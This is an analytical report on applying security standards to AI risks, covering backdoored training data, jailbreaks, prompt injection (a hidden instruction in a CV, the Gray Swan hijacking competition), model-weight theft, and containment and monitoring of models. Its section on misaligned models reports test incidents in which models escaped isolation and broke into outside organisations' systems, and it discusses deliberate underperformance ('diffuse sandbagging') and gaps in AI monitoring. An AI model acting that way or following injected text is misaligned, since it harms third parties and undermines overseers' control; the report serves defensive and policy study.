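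The paper's best evidence comes from medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage the safety risks of their products, but many paid little attention to hackers. In 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance telling them to consider cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress made this a legal duty. The paper also reports signs of the same neglect in AI. In one of Meta's technical reports on its Llama models, the word "safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on the model.

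The two aims can also conflict. Training a model to resist attacks often makes it less accurate in ordinary use, and two teams with separate targets are poorly suited to deciding how much accuracy to give up.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Lin and colleagues also recommend a unified approach to managing risk. Both papers are conceptual, and neither tests whether organisations that separate safety from security have fewer failures. The history of medical devices supports a compromise. Manufacturers had to attend to security once the regulator named it as a separate problem, but the same regulator already dealt with safety. For AI, a similar compromise would mean tracing the causes of safety and security failures separately while making one body responsible for the whole result.

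### Poisoned training data

Suppose a hospital trains a tool to find tumours on scans, and an attacker has tampered with a small share of the training scans, which is called data poisoning. If the attacker wants to make the tool less accurate overall, ordinary testing will probably reveal the damage. But the attacker may instead plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when a scan contains a particular trigger. The hospital's test scans don't contain the trigger, so the tool works normally on them.

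Data poisoning has an attacker, even though the attack happens long before the harm and the faulty tool looks much like one trained on carelessly prepared data. The backdoor exists only because someone tampered with the training data, so an investigator who blames the data and looks no further will miss the attacker.

The hospital may never be able to tell whether someone tampered with its data, because a mislabelled scan looks the same whether it came from a tired radiologist or a saboteur. Some precautions work in both cases, such as keeping records of where each scan came from and who changed it, but testing is reliable only if the errors are accidental. A representative sample of scans then gives a good estimate of how often the tool will be wrong. If there is a backdoor, the sample will almost certainly not contain the trigger, so the estimate will be misleading. A hospital that can't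 rule out tampering therefore needs to control who can change the data, and can't rely on the tool's accuracy score alone.

The same distinction applies to large AI models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. It treats harmful aims that someone engineered on purpose separately from those that arose by accident in training, and judges the risk from deliberate engineering to be low.

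### Misuse by customers

A fraudster who asks a chatbot to write convincing emails that appear to come from a bank is an attacker by the test of intent, because the harm would disappear if nobody intended it. But the fraudster has a valid, paid account, and the chatbot is writing good emails, as its developer built it to do. Passwords and access logs don't prevent this kind of harm, because nobody has broken in.

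Misuse is hard to classify under either paper's definitions. Lin and colleagues place deliberate misuse under security because the user intends harm, but they also define security as protecting the AI system, and the fraudster leaves the system intact. Qi and colleagues place the harm under safety because it falls on the bank's customers. For them, security applies once the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests and the fraudster tries to get around the refusal.

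These two stages need different kinds of governance. In the first, the developer has to decide what the model should refuse. A company may ask the model to write a fake bank email to test whether its staff can spot fraud, and that request can look exactly like a fraudster's. So the developer needs a policy on who may ask for what. Reasonable people will disagree about that policy, and no security standard can settle the disagreement.

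Once the developer has a policy, some users will try to get around it with a "jailbreak", a prompt that leads the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. This resembles cybersecurity because people are trying to breach a barrier. Developers typically teach refusals by collecting a large set of harmful requests and training the model to decline them. This works against people who simply ask, but determined attackers aren't limited to the requests in the set. Qi and colleagues complained in 2024 that early testing of language models had seldom included the attacks that security researchers use.

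Critics replied that jailbreaks hardly mattered, because a model's instructions for building a bomb were too crude to be useful. Qi and colleagues answered that developers should learn to protect a model's safeguards before models become more capable. That argument looks stronger now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that trials of how much the company's models could help with biological weapons had worrying results, and that the company blocked possible attempts to misuse the models for that purpose (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

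People also use the word "misuse" for cases in which nobody means harm. Lin and colleagues apply it to a person who relies on a chatbot's incorrect medical advice. A rule "against misuse" could require identity checks on suspicious customers or clearer warnings to trusting ones, but the warnings would not stop a fraudster. Other users provoke chatbots for amusement, as many did in 2016 with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced offensive messages. It is hard to say whether those users, who intended mischief, were attackers.

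Whether a harm is classified as an attack can affect who pays for it. Qi and colleagues read American law to mean that a company that released a model with no safeguards might be liable for the resulting harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user had bypassed its safeguards, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Companies therefore have a financial reason to describe a harm as an attack, and outsiders should trace the cause independently before accepting that description.

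### Misaligned models

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot that is given the goal of a room free of mess and disables its own vision so that it finds none. The fault lies in the design of the goal, and nobody intended the result, so by the test of intent there is no attacker.

However, a more capable misaligned model can do things that would count as a crime if a person did them. AI developers reported several such cases in 2026:

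- OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during the company's own tests of hacking ability. Its models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of its research systems, and also systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.
- Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet.
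- Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on deliberately. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

In each case the testers had reduced or removed the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability, so the cases don't show how often released models behave this way. But the affected organisations had still suffered an intrusion, and their defences had to deal with it like any other.

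People disagreed about the cause. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, and noted that the company had later backed away from it. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

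The letter named only the most immediate cause, misconfiguration. That cannot explain the British tests, where the institute had chosen to leave internet access on. The model exceeded its bounds in about a fifth of runs and stayed within them in the rest, so its own behaviour was part of the cause. Either a closed network or a model that kept to its task would have prevented the harm in both sets of tests. The network is much easier to fix, which gives a company a reason to prefer misconfiguration as the explanation.

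### Treating a model as an insider

Companies have long dealt with people who have legitimate access and may do damage with it. On 10 October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed treating advanced AI models the same way. Constantin (2026) summarises the proposal in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. A company would give each model an identity, limit what it can reach, log what it does and set boundaries around it. The controls would operate outside the model, and an authorised person could always stop it mid-task.

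Nadella set out seven principles:

- No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work.
- Every significant action should leave evidence that people can read and the model can't alter.
- Companies should keep testing the whole system, including how it copes with failures and attacks.
- Each company should decide for itself what a model may access and do.
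- Audits should not depend on the model under review.
- Companies should assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start.
- When something goes wrong, they should quickly tell the people affected and share the lessons.

Much of this is old security practice. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) traces the external controls to a 1970s security rule that no program may bypass or alter the mechanism that enforces its limits. Nadella sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and is cautious because any capable insider can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Strictly speaking, a misaligned model does neither. But the proposal's main attraction is that it covers misalignment without having to diagnose it, because a limit on what a model can reach works the same way whatever the reason for the model's behaviour.

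The comparison with employees has limits. A company can interview its staff, check their references and threaten to dismiss or prosecute them. Employees also tend to have different loyalties, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same fault. Nadella's first principle addresses this by requiring more than one model, though models from different developers may have learned similar faults from similar training.

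Logging every action also creates a great deal to read. After its first incidents, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of records, and the company found a fourth incident only in August, seven months after it happened. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. No team of people could have read that many records, so the company had little choice but to use an AI model. However, the reviewer came from the same family as the models under review, which is the kind of arrangement that Nadella's principles warn against.

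### OpenAI's containment and safety cases

OpenAI has put many of the same ideas into practice. After the Hugging Face incident, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would secure its research systems, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research. A month later, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

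OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the resulting system in three stages. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Its strongest models continually test the isolation so that engineers can find weaknesses first. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After public release, the company adds protection against misuse by customers. The company reviews each model before moving it from one stage to the next.

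OpenAI's *Control Room* describes an emergency brake, a central system connected to every job that runs a model for research. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the control system itself breaks down. An outside auditor could check both features with a stopwatch and a test job. Isolation is also easy to specify and test, at least for known connections. But the 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the job, and a person or monitoring system must first notice that something is wrong.

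OpenAI also wants to produce "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says documentation of this kind should be a condition of continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models develop complex new behaviour as they become more capable.

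A safety case for a bridge can rely on tested steel and known loads, but one for an AI model may have to include evidence that the model has no harmful aims. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made a model trustworthy or merely good at the tests. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk about verifying and auditing safety claims when companies don't yet make claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove.

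### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has made one of the most detailed attempts at such an argument. In the misalignment part of its 186-page *Risk Report* of August 2026, the company argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do serious harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given how it trained and tested them, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if it were wrong. It rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous rating, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

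METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

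METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called its own review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions were not changed. METR expects different terms for future reviews. The reviewers criticised Anthropic even though it could have blocked publication, so there is little sign that they softened their view. However, they could not test the models or inspect the safeguards themselves.

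If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do much covert harm, that reassurance won't last long. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow. A certificate based on this year's abilities would therefore be weak evidence about next year's model.

### What security controls can contain

A misaligned model can cause some harms only by accessing something it shouldn't, such as another company's network, a bank account or the file that holds its weights. Security controls work well against these harms. A company can close the connection, withhold the password or require a person to approve the payment, and an auditor can check that it has done so, without either needing to know what the model is trying to achieve.

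The controls help less when the harm lies in work that the model has permission to do. Suppose a company uses a model to write software or do research, and the model quietly does the work badly. It uses only the files it was supposed to use, and nothing in its log looks unusual. Anthropic's report discusses this risk separately as "diffuse sandbagging". A reviewer can catch some poor work by checking it against a known answer, but much research has no known answer, and companies use AI partly because people lack the time or skill to check everything. To know whether the model was doing its best, a company would need to understand the model itself.

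How widespread the misalignment is, and whether it is known, also matters. Anthropic considers a catastrophe "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it is hidden and affects the model's behaviour everywhere. Safeguards often rely on other models to monitor the misaligned one, and they are harder to trust when those models may share the fault.

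Tight containment also makes a model less useful. OpenAI can keep a model off the internet during training, but many customers want it to send emails, change databases and buy things on their behalf. Each of these permissions gives a misaligned model more opportunity to do harm. Security staff can enforce the limits the company chooses, but deciding how far to relax them requires evidence about how the model will behave with more freedom.

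## Which attacks on AI systems standards can handle

If the common claim is right, standards should work best against AI risks that clearly involve an attacker. Ordinary security standards carry over well to the theft of a model's weights, and fairly well to tampering with the data or components that go into an AI system. Attackers may also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI system that reads it follows them. Standards can limit the damage from prompt injection but can't yet stop it.

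### What the current documents require

Standards bodies and security agencies have produced several documents on protecting AI systems from attack, but few contain requirements that a company could pass or fail.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also known as NIST AI 100-2, classifies attacks on machine learning by the type of system, the stage in its life at which the attack happens, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It also describes possible defences. A company could use this taxonomy to write a threat model, but it imposes no requirements.

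NIST is also adapting its older cybersecurity guidance to AI. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists security controls for federal agencies, and a "control overlay" selects and adjusts the controls that matter for one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive AI (such as a tool that scores loan applications), single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. By 20 October 2026, it had published only a concept paper and an outline of the predictive AI overlay, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST was still asking readers about structure and level of detail in the outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026). NIST renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

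NIST's Cyber AI Profile is also unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft released in December 2025, applies the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Nearly a year later, NIST was still reviewing comments, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*. Even a finished profile is unlikely to give auditors a fixed threshold, because the underlying framework doesn't set one.

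On 17 February 2026 CAISI, the American centre for AI standards, launched an initiative on AI agents, which act for a user, for example by managing emails or buying goods. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans to help industry write standards, support open-source protocols, and fund research on how to secure agents and verify their identity. CAISI began by asking for public comments and set no requirements.

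In May the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, published advice that companies can use now. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies advise companies to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity programmes, because AI systems run on the same computers and networks as other software, but they warn that the relevant standards are immature.

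Of these bodies, only ETSI, a European standards organisation, has finished a standard with firm requirements. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) has 13 principles that cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Under each principle, provisions worded with "shall" are requirements and those worded with "should" are recommendations.

Some of ETSI's requirements are easy to audit. For example, developers must publish a policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities, which anyone can check. But developers must also ensure their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and the standard doesn't specify which attacks or how strong. That detail has to come from ETSI's separate document on assessing conformance. Companies that run AI systems may also consider cost and their tolerance for risk when they choose controls. As with ISO/IEC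 27001, two companies that both conform could have quite different levels of protection.

EN 304 223 is voluntary. National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. EN 304 223 isn't a harmonised standard, and European standards bodies are drafting a different document, prEN 18282, for the cybersecurity duties in the EU's AI Act.

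### Theft of model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, examines how thieves might steal a model. It identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. Many of these methods would be familiar to any security team. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives examples that include exploiting a software flaw that already has a patch and using someone's existing login.

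Neither method depends on what the stolen file contains. Installing patches promptly and limiting who can reach a company's data make model weights harder to steal, just as they make card numbers harder to steal. Two of the five Cyber Essentials controls, software updates and limits on user access, deal with these methods. RAND found that many existing security frameworks "lay strong foundations" for protecting weights.

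The weights of a leading model differ from most company files in who might want them. They contain the results of huge investments in data and computing power, so a foreign intelligence service may try much harder to get them than a card thief would. RAND defines five security levels according to the attackers that a system could probably keep out:

| Level | Attackers the system could probably keep out |
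|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same organisations, when the model is a top-priority target |

It is hard to say whether a company is "secure enough", but the levels split the problem into two easier parts. Governments and companies can debate which attackers a particular model needs protection from. Engineers can then work out which controls would stop those attackers, and auditors can check that the controls are in place.

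Outsiders don't know which level the leading companies have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might be starting SL4. The speaker stressed that this was an estimate and that none of it was public.

Standards become less reliable at the top security level, SL5. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026. SL5 attackers have expertise years ahead of anything published, so testers who know only published methods can't show that a system would keep these attackers out. An auditor could confirm that a company had installed every defence the standard lists, but judging whether those defences are enough requires knowledge that intelligence agencies keep secret.

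### Getting developers to follow a security standard

A standard for protecting weights does little good if developers can ignore it. Mitch and colleagues, who also work at RAND, compared four ways to get developers to adopt better security:

| Approach | Who it covers | Who checks | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | Government inspectors and testers | High | High | High |
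| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Developers who want federal contracts | Outside assessors | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Developers who choose to join | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers who choose to cooperate | No formal check | Low | Low | Low |

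The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on interviews, published literature and case studies of other industries, but their reasoning about voluntary schemes is convincing. Developers may not join a scheme whose requirements are strict enough to achieve much. Even Cyber Essentials, which requires only basic controls, has attracted few members.

Government enforcement is better suited to preventing the theft of model weights than to many other security problems. Criminals or a hostile state could use a stolen model against people who have never dealt with its developer, so the developer's customers have little reason to pay for stronger protection. Under the government-enforced scheme, government testers would also try to break in. They probably know more than private auditors about how foreign states attack, which matters most at SL4 and SL5. Since a developer can't get stolen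 weights back, penalties after a theft come too late to prevent the harm.

If a developer had already published a model's weights, none of the four approaches would keep the model from people who might misuse it.

### Tampering with data and components

Companies that build AI systems rarely make every part themselves. A hospital might download a model from one developer, adapt it with scans from several clinics, and connect it to software from other suppliers. An attacker could tamper with any of these. Standards address this mainly through provenance records, which show where each part came from and what has happened to it since.

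ETSI requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash for each model component they supply to others. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The hospital can repeat the calculation on the model it downloads, and if the result matches the published hash, nobody has altered the file since the developer calculated it. The hospital must get the published hash from a source that the attacker can't change, because otherwise the attacker could replace both the file and the hash.

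Developers who train on public data also have to document where it came from, how they obtained it and how they used it. ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If researchers discover that someone planted false medical articles on a website in March, a developer with good records can check whether it copied the site after the articles appeared. Without records, it might have to search an enormous dataset for material that was written to look ordinary.

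However, provenance records can be accurate even when the data are poisoned. The record would correctly show that the false articles came from that website on a particular day in March. ETSI expects that developers will usually discover poisoned data after training "(if at all)". Hashes have a similar weakness, because a developer who unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data will publish a hash that matches the faulty model. As the tumour-detection example showed, ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor either. A hospital and its supplier could therefore meet all these requirements and still use a model that an attacker can trigger.

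ETSI also allows companies to use poorly documented models or components if they justify the decision in writing (for example, that they found no other supplier), assess the risk and add other protections. This is a practical concession, but it means a system can meet the standard even though nobody knows where some of its parts came from.

AI agents make records harder to keep up to date. The six agencies recommend a registry of trusted components and a "software bill of materials", which is a list of everything in a piece of software. But they warn that agents and their tools may load new software while running, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. A list drawn up at installation won't include anything loaded later. The agencies therefore also advise companies to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions. An auditor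 can test that restriction by having the agent request a tool that isn't on the list. The company loses some flexibility, because someone has to approve each new tool before the agent can use it.

So records work well against tampering that happens after a developer has finished a component, and they help trace poisoned data once someone has found it. They are much weaker against an undetected attacker who got in before the component was finished.

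### Why prompt injection differs from older attacks

Suppose a recruiter's software uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text to their CV instructing the model to approve it, and the model does. The candidate has carried out a prompt injection without access to the recruiter's system.

Many security specialists think of prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous in his December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

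SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. When someone types a name into a website's search box, the site may insert the name into an SQL command. On a badly written site, an attacker can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Engineers solved this with "parameterised queries", in which the website sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as data and never runs it as a command, whatever the attacker types.

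Language models have no equivalent of the gap. A model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. The recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV reach it as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the CV starts and train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions. These measures make the model less likely to follow an instruction in the CV, but nothing in how the model works prevents it from doing so.

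David C thinks developers may never be able to fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has permission to do something and can be tricked into doing it for someone without that permission. Engineers can usually correct this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that with language models they can only make the attack less likely and less harmful.

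Filters that look for known attack phrases are especially weak because an attacker can endlessly reword the same instruction. Filters for known malicious software have the same weakness. David C advises companies to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

If an attack has a fix, a standard could get it adopted sooner. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made the attack rare. A standard that required parameterised queries from the start might have shortened that decade, because the requirement is precise and an auditor can check for it in the code. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix that a standard could require.

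David C's argument is about current language models, and someone may yet design one that separates instructions from data. There is already good evidence on how well the partial defences work.

### The Gray Swan competition

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan, together with CAISI, several AI developers and Britain's AI Security Institute, ran a public competition to find out how easily attackers could hijack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

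The competition offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people took part. They attacked 13 leading models during tasks such as handling email, reviewing code and using websites. The attacker controlled one piece of the material the model read, such as an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

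Participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack the models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. They succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The models took harmful actions more often than these success rates show, because many attacks failed only the concealment requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met that requirement in roughly half of those.

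Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote the paper, and those companies' models were among the hardest to hijack. But participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and most models faced a similar number of attackers, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation. More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its failure rate was weak (−0.31), and with only 13 models it could easily be due to chance.

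Real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt than the competition's participants, who could read the conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger's assistant usually has neither advantage. However, the competition didn't let participants adapt their attacks over several exchanges with the same agent, and doing so might have helped them.

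The models are also out of date. Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because people had chosen some of the attacks for working on the older model. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

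### Why a pass mark would not settle the matter

A standards body could turn the competition into a requirement by setting a maximum attack success rate of, say, 1%. Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed comfortably. A company might tolerate one failure in 200 if failures were accidents, but an attacker can keep trying. If an attacker sends an assistant 200 malicious emails, each with a 0.5% chance of hijacking it, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but in the competition the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off.

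The success rate also depends on the attackers' skill. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a laboratory with weaker testers would make the same model look safer. As with the Common Criteria, vendors would have a reason to choose that laboratory.

A fixed set of test attacks would soon go out of date too. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which new attacks easily got past defences that had scored perfectly on older tests. They therefore plan to keep repeating the competition with new scenarios. The same attack doesn't always work twice on the same model, so an auditor would have to run each one many times to reliably estimate how often it works.

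The six security agencies have similar doubts about tests of agents in general. They warn that results can change with small differences in wording and may not reflect how companies use the agents. They say this makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

The tests can still help buyers by showing that one model is much easier to hijack than another, and they give developers examples to train against. But a determined attacker could still hijack a model certified on the basis of these tests.

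### What limiting an agent's permissions achieves

Since nobody can guarantee that an agent will ignore a hidden instruction, security specialists try to limit what it could do if it followed one. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads material from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would be allowed to do. A company wouldn't let a stranger make payments from its bank account, so an assistant shouldn't be able to make payments while reading a stranger's email.

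Ordinary software outside the model can enforce such limits, so they hold even if the injected text has completely misled the model. Dziemian and colleagues likewise want developers to design systems in which outside text can't determine what the agent does next. The same limits also help contain a misaligned model.

Limits on permissions are much easier to write into a standard than resistance to prompt injection. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each permission. An auditor can read the list of permissions and try to make the system do something they don't allow.

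The six agencies describe a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record every action under the agent's own identity, so nothing looks wrong. Narrower permissions or a rule that a person must approve each payment would have prevented much of the damage. The agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

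But an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user would miss the deadline. An assistant that manages someone's inbox may well need permission to mark messages as read. The organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work, and limits on permissions would do little to prevent many of them.

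The word "needs" in ETSI's requirement also gives the company a lot of discretion. An agent that only sorts invoices needs very little access. But if the company wants the agent to run the whole purchasing department, it can truthfully say that the agent needs access to contracts and payments, and an auditor would have to accept that. The six agencies would advise against such an ambitious use. David C similarly writes that a language model may be the wrong tool where a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

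An attacker's presence is therefore not enough to make a risk suitable for standards. The same criminal might steal a model's weights and also plant instructions in emails for an AI agent to read. Standards can do much more about the theft, because engineers know which barriers keep most thieves out and auditors can check them. With prompt injection, much of the protection comes from deciding what work to give the agent. According to the common claim, deployment choices like this are among the causes of harm that standards can't address.

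## Turning a harm into a requirement that can be tested

An auditor can do little with a vague word like "needs" in ETSI's rule on permissions until someone defines it more precisely. The same is true of vague words in requirements for risks that have no attacker.

### What a testable requirement contains

Suppose a rule tells companies to install critical security updates within 14 days of release. An auditor can pick 50 laptops, compare the date of each update with the date on which the vendor released it, and count the late ones. A second auditor who checked the same laptops would get the same answer. Four things make this possible:

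- A measurable property, in this case the number of days between release and installation.
- A test method, which tells the auditor which machines to check and where to find the dates.
- A threshold of 14 days.
- Agreement on who sets the threshold. A bank might set it in a contract with a supplier, or a regulator might set it for a whole industry.

"The system must be fair" has none of these. For a hiring tool, the property could be the share of women it selects, the share of qualified women it selects, or how well its scores predict women's performance at work. Employers, software vendors and rejected applicants would probably prefer different properties, and the rule doesn't specify whose preference counts.

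Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* suggests that a rule is specific enough if a regulator can use it to judge a company's compliance against something other than the company's own choices. If the rule is too vague for that, the company has to decide what it means, and courts may later rely on the company's paperwork because they have nothing else to judge by.

In the article's example, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and parents with immigrant backgrounds were especially likely to be accused. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined adequate human review. A limit on false accusations might have exposed the problem sooner, but only if someone had been counting them.

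### The four-fifths rule

American employment law faced the same vagueness decades before AI hiring tools existed. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, sex and other characteristics. In 1971 the Supreme Court decided that an employer could break this law without intending to discriminate. The case concerned Duke Power, an electricity company that had required workers to have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with the jobs, and both kept out Black applicants more often than white ones. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination "disparate impact" or "adverse impact". But the law didn't specify how large the difference between groups had to be to count as disparate impact.

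In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies set a numerical threshold for adverse impact in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under this four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who get the job, as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 1978).

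Say an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants. The ratio of the selection rates is 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold, so the employer fails. If it had hired three more women, the ratio would have been 0.8 and it would have passed.

The guidelines contain all four parts of a testable requirement. They also keep employers from avoiding the test by not collecting the data. Employers must keep records of selection by race and sex, and if they don't, and they employ unusually few people from some group, the agencies may infer that their hiring has an adverse impact.

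The ratio is unreliable when there are few applicants. If the employer had hired 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the rates would again be 60% and 45%, but hiring one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.83, which passes. Even if a tool ignored sex and gave every applicant a 50% chance, luck would put one sex's rate below four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time with 20 men and 20 women, but almost never with 1,000 of each.

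The agencies may disregard a ratio below four-fifths if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. In that case they can look at results over a longer period, or at results from the same test used elsewhere in similar circumstances. They can also count a ratio above four-fifths against an employer if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice. For example, an employer that hires 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women has a ratio of 0.83, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The 0.8 threshold is therefore less decisive than the 14-day deadline for updates, and experts can disagree about cases on either side of 0.8.

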